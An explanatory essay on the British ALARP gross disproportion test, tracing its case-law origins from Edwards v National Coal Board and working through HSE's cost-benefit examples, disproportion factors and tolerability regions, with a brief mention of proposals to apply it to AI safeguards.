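# The ALARP gross disproportion test: choosing safety measures when only some harms have a price, and its possible use for AI safeguards

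## What the test asks and the terms it uses

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the gross disproportion test, a factory owner or a reactor operator may decline a further safety measure only when the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The main regulators that apply the test are the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplaces from building sites to offshore platforms, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The test is easiest to use on deaths and injuries, because British officials have agreed money values for them. Public alarm and damage to a river have no agreed value. There are now proposals to apply the test to artificial intelligence, where much of the feared harm also has no agreed value.

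### A guard on a machine

A workshop owner has a machine that jams, and workers clear the blockages by hand. The owner must decide whether to fit an interlocking guard, which stops the machine when someone opens it. The machine runs for only a few minutes a day, so the owner wonders whether the guard is worth the money. In one case reported by HSE, an animal bedding manufacturer was fined after a worker partially severed two fingers while clearing a blockage from machinery without such guards.

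The owner does not need a calculation to decide this, because guarding is established good practice. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator reaches decisions, discusses almost the same case. Where good practice calls for a guard against accidental contact with moving parts, HSE expects one however briefly the machine is used. Brief use lowers the risk and would count in the owner's favour in a calculation, but it does not excuse the owner from fitting the guard.

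Now suppose the owner has fitted the guard, and a supplier offers a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. The sensor would cost £57,000 over the life of the machine. No code of practice mentions it, so this time the owner has to weigh the cost against the risk, using the rest of the test's terms.

### The duty in law

The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Under section 3 the employer owes a similar duty to anyone else the business may affect, such as neighbours and customers. HSE uses the term "duty holder" for the person or organisation that has the duty, and its current statement of how it regulates identifies the duty holder as whoever creates the risk. Parliament set the goal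 but let the duty holder decide how to meet it.

The word ALARP does not appear in those sections. Engineers and regulators use it for the level of risk that remains once a duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, treats ALARP and the statutory phrase as interchangeable because both require comparing a risk with the trouble, time and money needed to control it. HSE's one exception is for formal legal documents, which must use the statutory phrase. The Ministry of Defence (2019) is more cautious and warns that the terms are "not always interchangeable", since a court will judge a defendant against the wording of the legislation. The choice of term therefore matters when drafting documents, but it does not change what the duty holder has to weigh.

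"Gross disproportion" comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board* and is not in the Act's general duties either. Regulators still follow the judgment, although there is now a move to replace the phrase in nuclear regulation.

If a case reaches court, section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In 1975 an MP asked whether the government would shift the burden of proof to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused on the grounds that defendants will already have considered, as part of their duty, what means of protection were practicable (Hansard, 1975). The argument has some force, because a company that has done the weighing already knows its reasons, while a prosecutor would have to reconstruct them.

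### The order of the work

A regulator expects the duty holder to begin with relevant good practice, meaning the established controls that the regulator accepts as normally enough to reduce a given risk to ALARP. For most workplaces the inquiry more or less ends there. Where the hazard is high or the circumstances fall outside the usual standards, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) gives a longer sequence:

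1. Review what accidents could happen and the arrangements for preventing and containing them.
2. Identify the good practice that is relevant.
3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measure would reduce the risk further.
5. Decide which of the extra measures are reasonably practicable, and carry those out.

In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its October 2025 guide for inspectors, ONR frames the last two steps as questions: what more could be done to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't this be done? This order puts the burden of argument on the duty holder. Once someone has identified a workable measure, the presumption is that it will be adopted unless the duty holder can show gross disproportion.

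Some sources of good practice carry more weight than others. Approved Codes of Practice carry the most, because a defendant who has ignored one will lose unless they can show that they complied with the law in some other way. Regulators' published guidance ranks second, followed by the standards of bodies such as the British Standards Institution, and then by an industry's unwritten but well-established habits. ONR describes relevant good practice as a regulatory policy concept with no legal basis of its own. Instead of following any of these sources, a duty holder may use other measures that control the risk at least as well.

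Good practice is also a lower standard than best practice. If a few employers adopt a stricter standard, HSE tells its staff not to enforce it against the rest until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. The firms that went further may drop back to the accepted level. Good practice still changes as knowledge of a hazard improves or a control becomes cheaper. Owners of old plant must compare what they have with what a new plant would need.

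This approach helps least with new technology, where there is little or no established practice to copy. The duty holder follows whatever practice exists and then works from first principles, comparing the benefit of each further measure with the sacrifice it requires. In such cases, ONR wants the duty holder to start its review with the safest option, so that it has to justify each step down from there.

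### The rule for refusing a measure

The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let C be the sacrifice, B the money value of the risk that the measure would remove, and k the disproportion factor. The duty holder may refuse the measure only if

C > k × B

Under the gross disproportion test, k is larger than 1, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth in money. The same measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where k is 1.

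To find B, the analyst multiplies the fall in the likelihood of an accident by the money value of the harm. Suppose the sensor has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a serious injury over the machine's life. The Department for Transport valued the prevention of a serious road injury at £191,462 in 2012 prices. If we use that road figure for the sensor, B is about £19,000, and the £57,000 sensor costs about three times its benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the gross disproportion test, the owner may refuse it if k is 2 but must buy it if k is 5.

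The result of the test therefore depends heavily on k, but the law sets no value for it. ONR acknowledges that there is no definitive legal guidance on where gross disproportion begins. HSE's general position is that the greater the initial risk, the greater the disproportion a duty holder should accept.

The one-in-ten chance was a guess, as such inputs often are, so the owner can instead calculate how high the sensor's chance of preventing an injury must be before the test requires the sensor. With k at 2, the answer is about 15 per cent. This is a break-even value, which is the value an uncertain or unpriced quantity must reach for the decision to change. Arguing about whether 15 per cent is plausible is often easier than defending an exact estimate.

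Regulators also restrict what may go into C. The duty holder can count the cost of buying, installing, running and maintaining the measure, and profit lost during any extra days the plant must shut for the work. It must subtract savings from fewer breakdowns and less property damage. It cannot count the extra cost of a deluxe version if a standard one would be adequate, or costs that fall on other businesses. Its ability to pay is also excluded, and ONR holds every duty holder to the same standard regardless of size or resources.

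The inequality is only part of the judgement. HSE tells its staff that there is no simple formula for what is ALARP, and ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative, with cost-benefit analysis as a supplement that can never be the whole argument. A duty holder also may not use a calculation to avoid relevant good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably as good or better, so the workshop owner could not have used the machine's short running time to justify going without the guard.

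### Putting a price on a prevented death

For fatal risks, the accepted price is the value of preventing a fatality, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. The name misleads people, and HSE has had to explain that the figure does not put a value on anyone's life. In HSE's example, a value of £1 million means that cutting a risk of death by one in 100,000 is worth about £10 to an average person. If 100,000 people each gain that reduction, it is worth about £1 million to them in total, and one fewer of them is expected to die.

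HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, a figure it took from road safety appraisal. It doubled this for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them. By 2012 the Department for Transport's value for a fatal road casualty was £1,703,822, in that year's prices. Both figures are too old to use in a current decision, so an analyst should take the official value and its price year from the latest edition of the department's *TAG data book*, a set of tables for transport appraisal. The railways have their own value for safety decisions, which the rail safety body RSSB revised in 2025–26, according to its *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*.

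Analysts often use the cost per fatality averted, which is a measure's cost divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. A £6 million measure that should prevent two deaths costs £3 million per fatality averted. If deaths are the only harm counted, dividing the cost per fatality averted by the value of preventing a fatality gives the ratio of C to B.

HSE tells new staff that spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. The second judgement depends on the likelihood of the explosion, which HSE leaves out. At £1 million per death, 150 deaths come to £150 million, so in an ordinary cost-benefit comparison the measure is worth its cost only if it removes at least a 1-in-150 chance of the explosion. If the chance were one in a million,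 B would be £150, and no plausible k would justify the measure on the priced deaths alone.

Many people would still hesitate to refuse the measure, and the value of preventing a fatality cannot be used to judge whether they are right. It is an average over small individual risks. It does not measure the compensation a court would award for a particular death, or any additional public horror at 150 people dying together rather than separately. Such reactions are unpriced harm, meaning harm with no accepted money value in the analysis, whereas the deaths themselves are priced. When HSE makes regulations, it allows for this by using the analysis to inform the decision but not determine it, and it may also consider politics and equity.

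### The tolerability regions

HSE also sorts risks by their overall size, using a tolerability framework that it devised for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended to other hazards. The framework divides risks into three regions, and HSE expresses the boundaries between them as a person's yearly chance of death.

| Region | Workers | Public | HSE's usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Rule the activity out unless the risk can come down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
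| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Expect proper assessment, risks at ALARP and periodic review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Seldom press for more |

The public limit is stricter because it applies to people who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". For example, the yearly risk of death in construction in 1999–2000 was 1 in 21,438, well inside the tolerable region. Public concern can lead HSE to act even when the average risk is low. The risk to the public from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, low enough to count as broadly acceptable, yet HSE still took enforcement action where landlords had skipped simple safety checks and endangered their tenants. HSE has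 a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

According to ONR, the legal ALARP duty applies whatever the size of the risk, so it covers every row of the table, not just the middle one. Regulators use the regions to decide where to direct their attention.

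A risk can be broadly acceptable and still not be ALARP. Suppose a loose fitting exposes each of a hundred workers to a one-in-two-million chance of death per year, and a bracket that costs £50 would remove the danger for ten years. Using the 2012 value of preventing a fatality, that reduction in risk is worth about £850. An employer who doesn't fit the bracket is in breach, though an inspector may never raise the matter because other sites are more dangerous.

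Conversely, an operator may have done everything reasonably practicable at an ageing plant and still leave people facing an unacceptable risk. The operator has met the ALARP duty, but ONR gives such a plant its closest attention. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects operations to stop unless there is no safer alternative.

HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 with minor changes in 2003, and has moved the earlier versions to the National Archives. It still relies on the principles of the tolerability framework and does not intend to change them.

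## A mine roof: how the courts made the test

The gross disproportion test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a lawsuit over the death of a coal miner. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection would have revealed it. Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident.

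Section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an online summary of the case, describes this duty as absolute, with one exception. Under section 102(8), the owner was not liable if it could prove that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable". Timber supports would have made the road more secure, so the Board had to rely on this exception to justify leaving them out.

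The Board relied on cost as its excuse. Nothing had marked this stretch of road as dangerous, so the Board argued that guarding against hidden slants would mean propping or lining every road in every mine, "an altogether impossible burden". The widow's lawyers replied that cost was irrelevant. They said the excuse covered unforeseen accidents and interference by outsiders, and that an owner who left walls bare to save money could not use it. They added that if the court did count the cost of timbering every road, it must also count all the miners the timber would protect. The trial judge sided with the Board.

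The lawyers' second point was sound. Timbering a thousand similar roads costs roughly a thousand times as much as timbering one, but it also removes roughly a thousand times the risk, so the ratio of cost to risk removed barely changes. A huge total bill may be a reason to do the work in stages, but it does not show that the work is disproportionate.

In 1949 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. All three judges accepted that cost could count, Singleton LJ (Lord Justice Singleton) with some reluctance, but they disagreed about what to compare. Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died. Roughly half of its 400 or so yards already had supports, and he saw no reason why the rest could not have had them too. Tucker LJ also looked mainly at that road, but would have considered evidence that the Board had a plan for securing all its roads and had not yet reached this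 one. Asquith LJ thought the comparison should cover all the Board's roads, because nobody could predict where a slant lay.

The Board lost under every version of the test because it brought so little evidence. More than half of the existing roads had artificial supports, yet the Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this one.

### Asquith's formula

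Later lawyers quote Asquith's judgment more than the other two. It built on Lord Atkin's opinion in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, a House of Lords case from the 1930s about a mine machine that stood unguarded for a few minutes during a repair. Lord Atkin had excused the owner because the time, trouble and expense of protecting people in some other way were "so disproportionate", and Asquith added the word "gross".

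Online copies of the formula differ. CASCAIDr, citing the All England law report, has "degree of risk" where the King's Bench report has "quantum of risk". A short online digest, also headed *Edwards v National Coal Board*, omits the opening words. The phrases below follow page 712 of the King's Bench report, most of which Old Square Chambers' *Baker v. Quantum* (2009) reproduces.

- "Reasonably practicable" is "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". The owner does not have to do everything that engineering allows.
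- "A computation must be made by the owner", and Asquith added that it belongs to a time before the accident. Hindsight about where the slant lay therefore counts for nothing.
- "The quantum of risk" goes on one side of the scales. Asquith did not explain whether this meant only the likelihood of an injury or its severity as well. Later in 1949, in a negligence case about a one-eyed mechanic, he held that only likelihood mattered. The House of Lords unanimously rejected that view, and courts now count both.
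- "The sacrifice", on the other side, may be "in money, time or trouble". It is the sacrifice that the safety measure itself involves.
- The owner escapes if there is "a gross disproportion between them", which Asquith explained as "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".
- An owner who shows this will "discharge the onus", meaning the burden of proof.

Asquith's explanation of "gross disproportion" is stricter than many modern uses of the phrase. The workshop owner's sensor cost three times the money value of the risk it removed, and few people would call a risk worth a third of the cost "insignificant". Read literally, his words imply a disproportion factor well above 3.

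Nobody in the case carried out the computation described in the judgment. The judges put no price on a miner's life, and the Board gave them no adequate estimate of the risk or of the cost of removing it. They were asking whether some quantity of timber, labour and delay was too much to demand to reduce the chance that a rock fall would kill someone. Tucker's only guidance on how to weigh cost against risk was that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have, which is close to HSE's position today.

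The lack of a common unit may help explain why the courts required the disproportion to be gross. Someone comparing unlike things by judgement alone can tell when one far outweighs the other, but not when the difference is slight. Once officials have put a money value on preventing a death, an analyst can detect a small excess of cost over benefit, so anyone who still wants a disproportion factor above 1 needs another reason for it.

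### A mine owner who won

The facts in *Marshall v Gotham* were similar, but this time the owner won. A fall of marl, a soft clay-like rock, had killed a workman in a gypsum mine. It was caused by slickenside, a geological condition that nobody knew how to detect before a fall. Regulations of 1938 required the company to make its roofs secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The company had a system of tapping the roof but did not use props. The workman's side lost in the Court of Appeal (*Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld*, 1952) and appealed, arguing that the company could have propped every roof and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

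The House of Lords, in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), rejected that argument. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) later set out the main passages, and none of them contains the word "gross". Lord Reid's test was that an owner must take a practicable precaution unless "in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He gave four reasons for excusing this company:

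1. The danger was very rare.
2. Propping would have taken considerable trouble and expense, though not a prohibitive amount.
3. Props would not have given anything like complete protection.
4. Props would have given the miners a false sense of security.

Most of this reasoning fits the inequality in the previous section. The rarity of the danger and the weakness of the props reduce B, the value of the risk removed. The false sense of security reduces B further if miners would have taken less care. The trouble and expense make up C. An analyst could accept all four reasons and still insist on a disproportion factor of 5.

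Lord Keith could not accept that the proportion between risk and sacrifice was the only thing that mattered, and he doubted that any general test could safely determine whether an employer had done enough. Lord Oaksey adopted Jenkins LJ's formula from the court below, which required the owner to do what was reasonable on the best assessment available immediately before the accident.

It is hard to tell whether *Marshall* changed the law. The danger was very rare, the expense considerable and the remedy partial, so the expense might well have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. If it was, the company would have won under Asquith's formula too. But the House of Lords ranked above the Court of Appeal, and its judges chose broader and apparently milder wording.

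### Who must prove what

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured worker must prove that the employer failed to take reasonable steps. The old safety statutes moved part of that burden to the employer. In the 1960s a majority of the House of Lords confirmed this for factories in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons*. The worker must prove that the workplace was unsafe, and the employer must then plead and prove that making it safe was not reasonably practicable.

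This shift decided *Edwards*. The trial judge had rejected the widow's negligence claim because the slant could not have been foreseen or detected, and the widow did not pursue that claim on appeal. She won under the statute because the Board had not proved its excuse. The evidence will often be too thin to settle a comparison between things as different as timber and lives, and the party with the burden of proof then loses.

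Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on the accused in a criminal court. But in *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope held that the Act covers material risks, not "trivial or fanciful" ones. Injured people cannot sue for breach of the Act's general duties, but according to the casebook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, the older civil cases still influence how lawyers understand the phrase.

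An employer that never weighed the risk against the burden of a safety measure can still defend itself. In *Baker*, a 2009 Court of Appeal decision about factory noise, Smith LJ held that such an employer could show that the measure would not have been reasonably practicable even if it had known of the risk and made the comparison. This is harder to show years later, without records from the time.

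### The European Commission's challenge

In 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to court over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble said this aim should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". The Commission argued that British law subordinated it by letting employers cite the cost of prevention as a defence. Agence Europe's *Commissions arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* also reported the concern that what counts as an unreasonable cost is subjective and employers could always dispute it.

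The British government defended the phrase by stressing that it gave employers only a narrow excuse. The employer had to show gross disproportion, meaning that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice, and the courts ignored the employer's own finances.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the action in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents regardless of fault. The Commission had also conceded that employers need not remove every risk, and that an employer might reasonably conclude that some risks were too small to need any measures. The Court found that, given these concessions, the Commission had not explained what the directive required that British law did not.

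The European Court ruled only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. It did not examine how much weight cost should have, and it neither approved nor rejected the word "gross". Both sides read more into the ruling than that. HSE announced it under the headline *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007). The trade union institute ETUI-REHS reported, in *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007), that the Court had accepted financial limits on the duty to ensure safety.

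### "An unjustified gloss"

Four years after the British government relied on gross disproportion in Luxembourg, a judge in Britain's highest court questioned whether the test was law. The case concerned Mrs Baker, who had worked in a knitting factory from the age of 15. For 18 years she was exposed to noise averaging about 85 decibels over the working day, which slightly damaged her hearing. The official code of practice at the time set a limit of 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 required her employer to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

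The Court of Appeal found for her in 2009. According to Old Square Chambers, whose barristers represented her, Smith LJ held that a measure could be reasonably practicable even if its cost was disproportionate, unless it was grossly so. Ear protectors were not difficult or expensive to provide, so the employer had no excuse for not supplying them from January 1978.

The Supreme Court reversed this by three votes to two. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. An employer that kept to the accepted limit had therefore not run an unsafe workplace and did not need the excuse. He discussed it anyway. Smith LJ had written that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a precaution. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the Act required the employer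 simply to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. His objection, if correct, must also apply to a test of gross disproportion, which is harder for employers to meet.

Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* read the majority as requiring some disproportion, which "need not be gross", and the two dissenting judges, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, as keeping the gross disproportion test. All five agreed that the employer has the burden of proof, so the disagreement is about how much stricter the statutory duty is than ordinary negligence. Smith LJ thought the duty was stricter in both who must prove the case and how the court weighs cost. Lord Mance thought the weighing was largely the same under both, which leaves the burden of proof as the main difference.

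Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. A lower court must follow the reasoning on which a Supreme Court decision rests, but it may depart from comments that were not necessary to the decision. One reason to treat the remark as binding is that it appears in the lead judgment, with which Lord Saville agreed (UK Supreme Court press summary, 2011). In *Back to the future?*, Cetnik and Keen (2011) thought the case might affect how courts interpret statutes well beyond deafness claims.

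The case against is stronger. Lord Mance wrote that the question of whether Smith LJ's approach was correct "does not strictly arise", because he had already decided that the workplace was safe. Jacklin (2020), in *Baker v Quantum [2011] UKSC 17*, reads the judgment in the same way. The remark also concerned the Factories Act, not the 1974 Act, although both use the same key words.

But much the same objection applies to Asquith. The Coal Board had offered so little evidence that it would have lost under an ordinary balance of cost and risk, so the court did not need the word "gross" to decide *Edwards* either. The size of the disproportion did not decide either case. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) explains that a November 2025 proposal to drop Asquith's version from nuclear regulation would give effect to Lord Mance's version.

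## An explosion at a chemical plant: the test with every harm priced

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of what an operator should and should not count, contains a complete example of the computation that Asquith described in *Edwards*. In the example, a process at an invented chemical plant could explode, and the only harms are deaths and injuries, which all have official money values.

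The plant will run for 25 years. An explosion would kill 20 people and cause 40 major and 200 minor injuries, and analysts put its likelihood at one in 100,000 per year. HSE asks how much the company could reasonably spend to eliminate the risk. For each kind of harm, the analyst multiplies the number of people affected by the value of preventing one such harm, the yearly likelihood of an explosion, and the 25 years.

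| Harm | People | Value of preventing one | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The total is B in the inequality C > k × B. It is small because the explosion, which would cause casualties valued at £32.8 million, has only about a one in 4,000 chance of happening in 25 years.

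HSE then applies a disproportion factor of 10, because an explosion like this would hurt so many people, and says a higher figure is unlikely. Ten times £8,200 is £82,000, roughly the most the law could require the company to spend. A company that wants to use a smaller factor has to justify it.

The £82,000 limit is for a measure that removes the whole risk. If a measure removed only 60 per cent of it, the limit would fall to £49,200. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), a talk by an HSE inspector to pipeline operators, still recommended assuming complete elimination as the simplest way to begin. If a measure costs too much even on that assumption, there is no need to estimate how much of the risk it would remove.

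The money values are now out of date. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is the human cost, and the rest covers lost output, health care and other financial costs. At this value, the 20 deaths alone contribute £11,320 to B, which raises the limit to at least £113,200. The injuries are harder to update because HSE now classifies them by time off work. Its figure of £45,600 for an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more is an average that includes many injuries far milder than those from an explosion.

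### Costs, savings and side effects

The company can count the cost of buying, installing and running the measure, the cost of training staff, and any continuing losses if the measure slows production. Production that is only postponed during installation does not count as lost. If an oil platform stops for a month while engineers fit new equipment, the oil is still in the field afterwards, so HSE lets the operator count the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. An operator whose case depends on lost production must also show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the result.

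Savings reduce C. Suppose the explosion would also destroy £100 million worth of plant. A one-in-4,000 chance of losing £100 million is an expected loss of £25,000, so a measure that removes the risk and costs £100,000 has a net cost of £75,000. That is below the £82,000 limit, so the company must adopt the measure. If it ignored the saving, it would wrongly conclude that it could refuse.

Some companies add such savings to B instead. In this example B would rise to £33,200 and the limit to £332,000, because the factor multiplies the company's own property losses along with the deaths and injuries. HSE notes that this can bias the result in favour of safety. HSE itself treats the avoided damage as a cost saving, so the factor does not multiply it.

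Other consequences of an accident do belong in B, including the cost of evacuating people, sending emergency services and decontaminating the area, and environmental damage where the regulations cover it. HSE's example leaves all of these out, so £8,200 would be too low for a real plant. HSE does not require a company to consider its reputation, share price or market share, though it recognises that these often influence whether a company invests in safer technology.

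A measure may also create new risks. A site could store a dangerous chemical in drums instead of one large tank, which would protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors in its Hazardous Installations Directorate (HID), says to subtract the added risk to workers from the measure's benefit, to the extent that the operator controls that risk.

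### Discounting and doubtful estimates

In the £8,200 figure, a death prevented in 25 years' time has the same value as one prevented tomorrow. Analysts usually discount costs and benefits, counting later ones for less. The Treasury's standard rate is 3.5 per cent a year. HSE uses an effective rate of 1.5 per cent for health and safety benefits, because it expects people to value safety about 2 per cent more each year as they become richer.

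Discounting can change the answer in either direction. The benefit in the example is £328 a year, which comes to about £6,800 over 25 years when discounted at 1.5 per cent. With a factor of 10, discounting lowers the limit from £82,000 to about £68,000. A company could then refuse a measure that costs £75,000 at the start, which it would have had to adopt without discounting.

Discounting can reverse the decision on a measure that costs nothing at first but £3,500 a year to run. Its undiscounted cost is £87,500, which is above the £82,000 limit. Discounted at 3.5 per cent, the cost is only about £57,700, well below the new limit of £68,000, so the company must adopt it. To cover such cases, HSE requires a company that rejects a measure with large future costs to show that discounting would not have reversed the decision. HSE is also wary of rejections that depend on periods longer than 50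 years.

Errors in the likelihood of the explosion matter more. HID warns its inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Rushton cited a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said that people can make risk data support any conclusion if they manipulate it for long enough.

HSE therefore expects a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the doubtful inputs and checks whether the decision changes too. Suppose a measure costs £200,000, about 24 times the £8,200 benefit. With a factor of 10, the limit is £82,000, so the company could refuse the measure on the analysts' estimate. But if the explosion were three times as likely as they thought, the benefit would be £24,600 and the limit £246,000, and the company would have to adopt it. The decision changes when the likelihood reaches about one in 41,000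 per year.

According to the checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a measure's cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, a company cannot make a compelling case for refusing it unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value. The £200,000 measure costs 2.4 times the limit, so the company would need better evidence about the likelihood before refusing.

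### Where the factor of 10 comes from

HSE has not set a formula for the disproportion factor, so regulators and companies use rules of thumb. HSE suggested one influential set in its submission to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's nuclear inspectors adopted these figures as their starting point.

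HID uses similar figures. For risks close to the broadly acceptable region, the factor is at least 1 and possibly at least 2. At the boundary of the unacceptable region it is at least 10, and between the two boundaries inspectors use professional judgement. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, gave 10 as a suggested upper value, rather than a minimum. Rushton told the pipeline operators that the factor was rarely above about 30.

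The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) guide *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a single disproportion factor of 10 unless a company has already established its own value. This is simpler than HSE's sliding scale and stricter on low risks. It also makes it harder for companies to argue for a smaller factor when a measure turns out to be expensive.

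None of these documents bases its figures on evidence about what the factor should be. The courts had some reason to require gross disproportion when they were comparing timber with lives by judgement alone, but here all the costs and harms are already in pounds. One remaining reason is uncertainty, since a large factor protects people if the likelihood of an accident could be ten times higher than the estimate. But HSE also wants cautious inputs, and an analyst who triples the likelihood to be safe and then applies a factor of 10 has in effect used a factor of 30.

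Another possible reason is that a disaster is worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents. HSE raises the factor when the consequences are severe, which is why it used 10 for the explosion. But B already includes all 20 deaths, so a higher factor counts them again. The withdrawn COMAH guidance noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight by formula, and its preferred measure of risk was the expected number of deaths. Anyone who wants the extra weight therefore has to justify it by something the calculation left out, such as public alarm.

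### Goose's step-by-step method

Goose (2006), in *Gross Disproportion, Step by Step*, tried to replace these rules of thumb with a formula. Goose had assessed safety reports from major-hazard sites for HSE, but published the method as a personal proposal. The analyst calculates three scores from the total frequency of accidents, the expected number of deaths per year, and the number of deaths in the worst accident.

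- "How bad?" is the logarithm, to base 10, of the average number of deaths per accident.
- "How risky?" is the logarithm of 100,000 times the expected number of deaths per year.
- "How variable?" is the logarithm of the deaths in the worst accident divided by the average deaths per accident.

The analyst raises any score below 1 to 1, multiplies the three scores together and adds 3, so the factor is always at least 4.

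One of Goose's examples is a site with two 80-tonne chlorine tanks, where an average accident would kill 2.52 people and the worst would kill 4,515. Its scores of 1, 2.8 and 3.3 give a factor of 12.2 for the whole site. The method can also produce a separate factor for each part of a site. At a liquefied petroleum gas depot, the factor is 9.7 for the whole site but only 4 for the pipework at the storage outlet.

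For HSE's explosion, the method gives a much lower factor than HSE chose. There is only one possible accident, so the average and worst death tolls are both 20, and the expected number of deaths is 0.0002 per year. The first two scores are each 1.3 and the third is 1, which makes the factor 4.7. Goose would round this to 5, which would limit spending to £41,000, half of HSE's figure.

The formula gives two analysts with the same data the same factor. Goose counted deaths twice on purpose, and the formula makes this explicit. But it offers no independent support for a factor of 10, because Goose scaled the scores down so that fewer results would exceed 10, to match the published guidance. An earlier version, which used whole-number scores from 1 to 3, gave 21 for the chlorine tanks, while the preferred version gives 10.3. The paper claims no "underlying scientific truth" for the formula and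 offers it as a workable method for practitioners.

### The same test as a cost per fatality averted

Many engineers prefer to divide the cost per fatality averted by the value of preventing a fatality. UKOPA demonstrates this with fictional figures for a pipeline in a suburb. The operator could lay 100 metres of protective slabs over the pipe for £125,000, or £3,125 a year over 40 years. The slabs would reduce the expected number of casualties per year from 0.000441 to 0.0000768. Dividing the yearly cost by this reduction gives about £8.6 million per casualty averted. UKOPA values preventing a fatality at £2.5 million, so the ratio is 3.4, far below 10. Extra patrols would have a ratio of 4.1. UKOPA concludes that the risk is not yet ALARP, and that the operator should consider either measure or a combination.

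The shortcut can mislead if the analyst counts only deaths. In HSE's example, removing the risk of explosion prevents an expected 0.005 deaths, so a £70,000 measure would cost £14 million per death averted. That is 11.2 times the £1.25 million at which HSE values preventing a death, and a company using a factor of 10 would reject the measure. When injuries are included, £70,000 is only 8.5 times the benefit, and the company must adopt the measure. UKOPA partly avoids this problem by defining a casualty as someone who dies or suffers life-changing injuries.

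Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, has made its version of the method compulsory. According to UKOPA's guide, the operator divides the cost of a measure by its lifetime in years and by the reduction in expected deaths per year, then divides the result by a reference value of at least €3.1 million. This value comes from the cost that the Irish roads agency assigns to a fatal accident. The operator can refuse a measure only if the final ratio is at least 2, and needs a robust justification to refuse one if the ratio is below 10.

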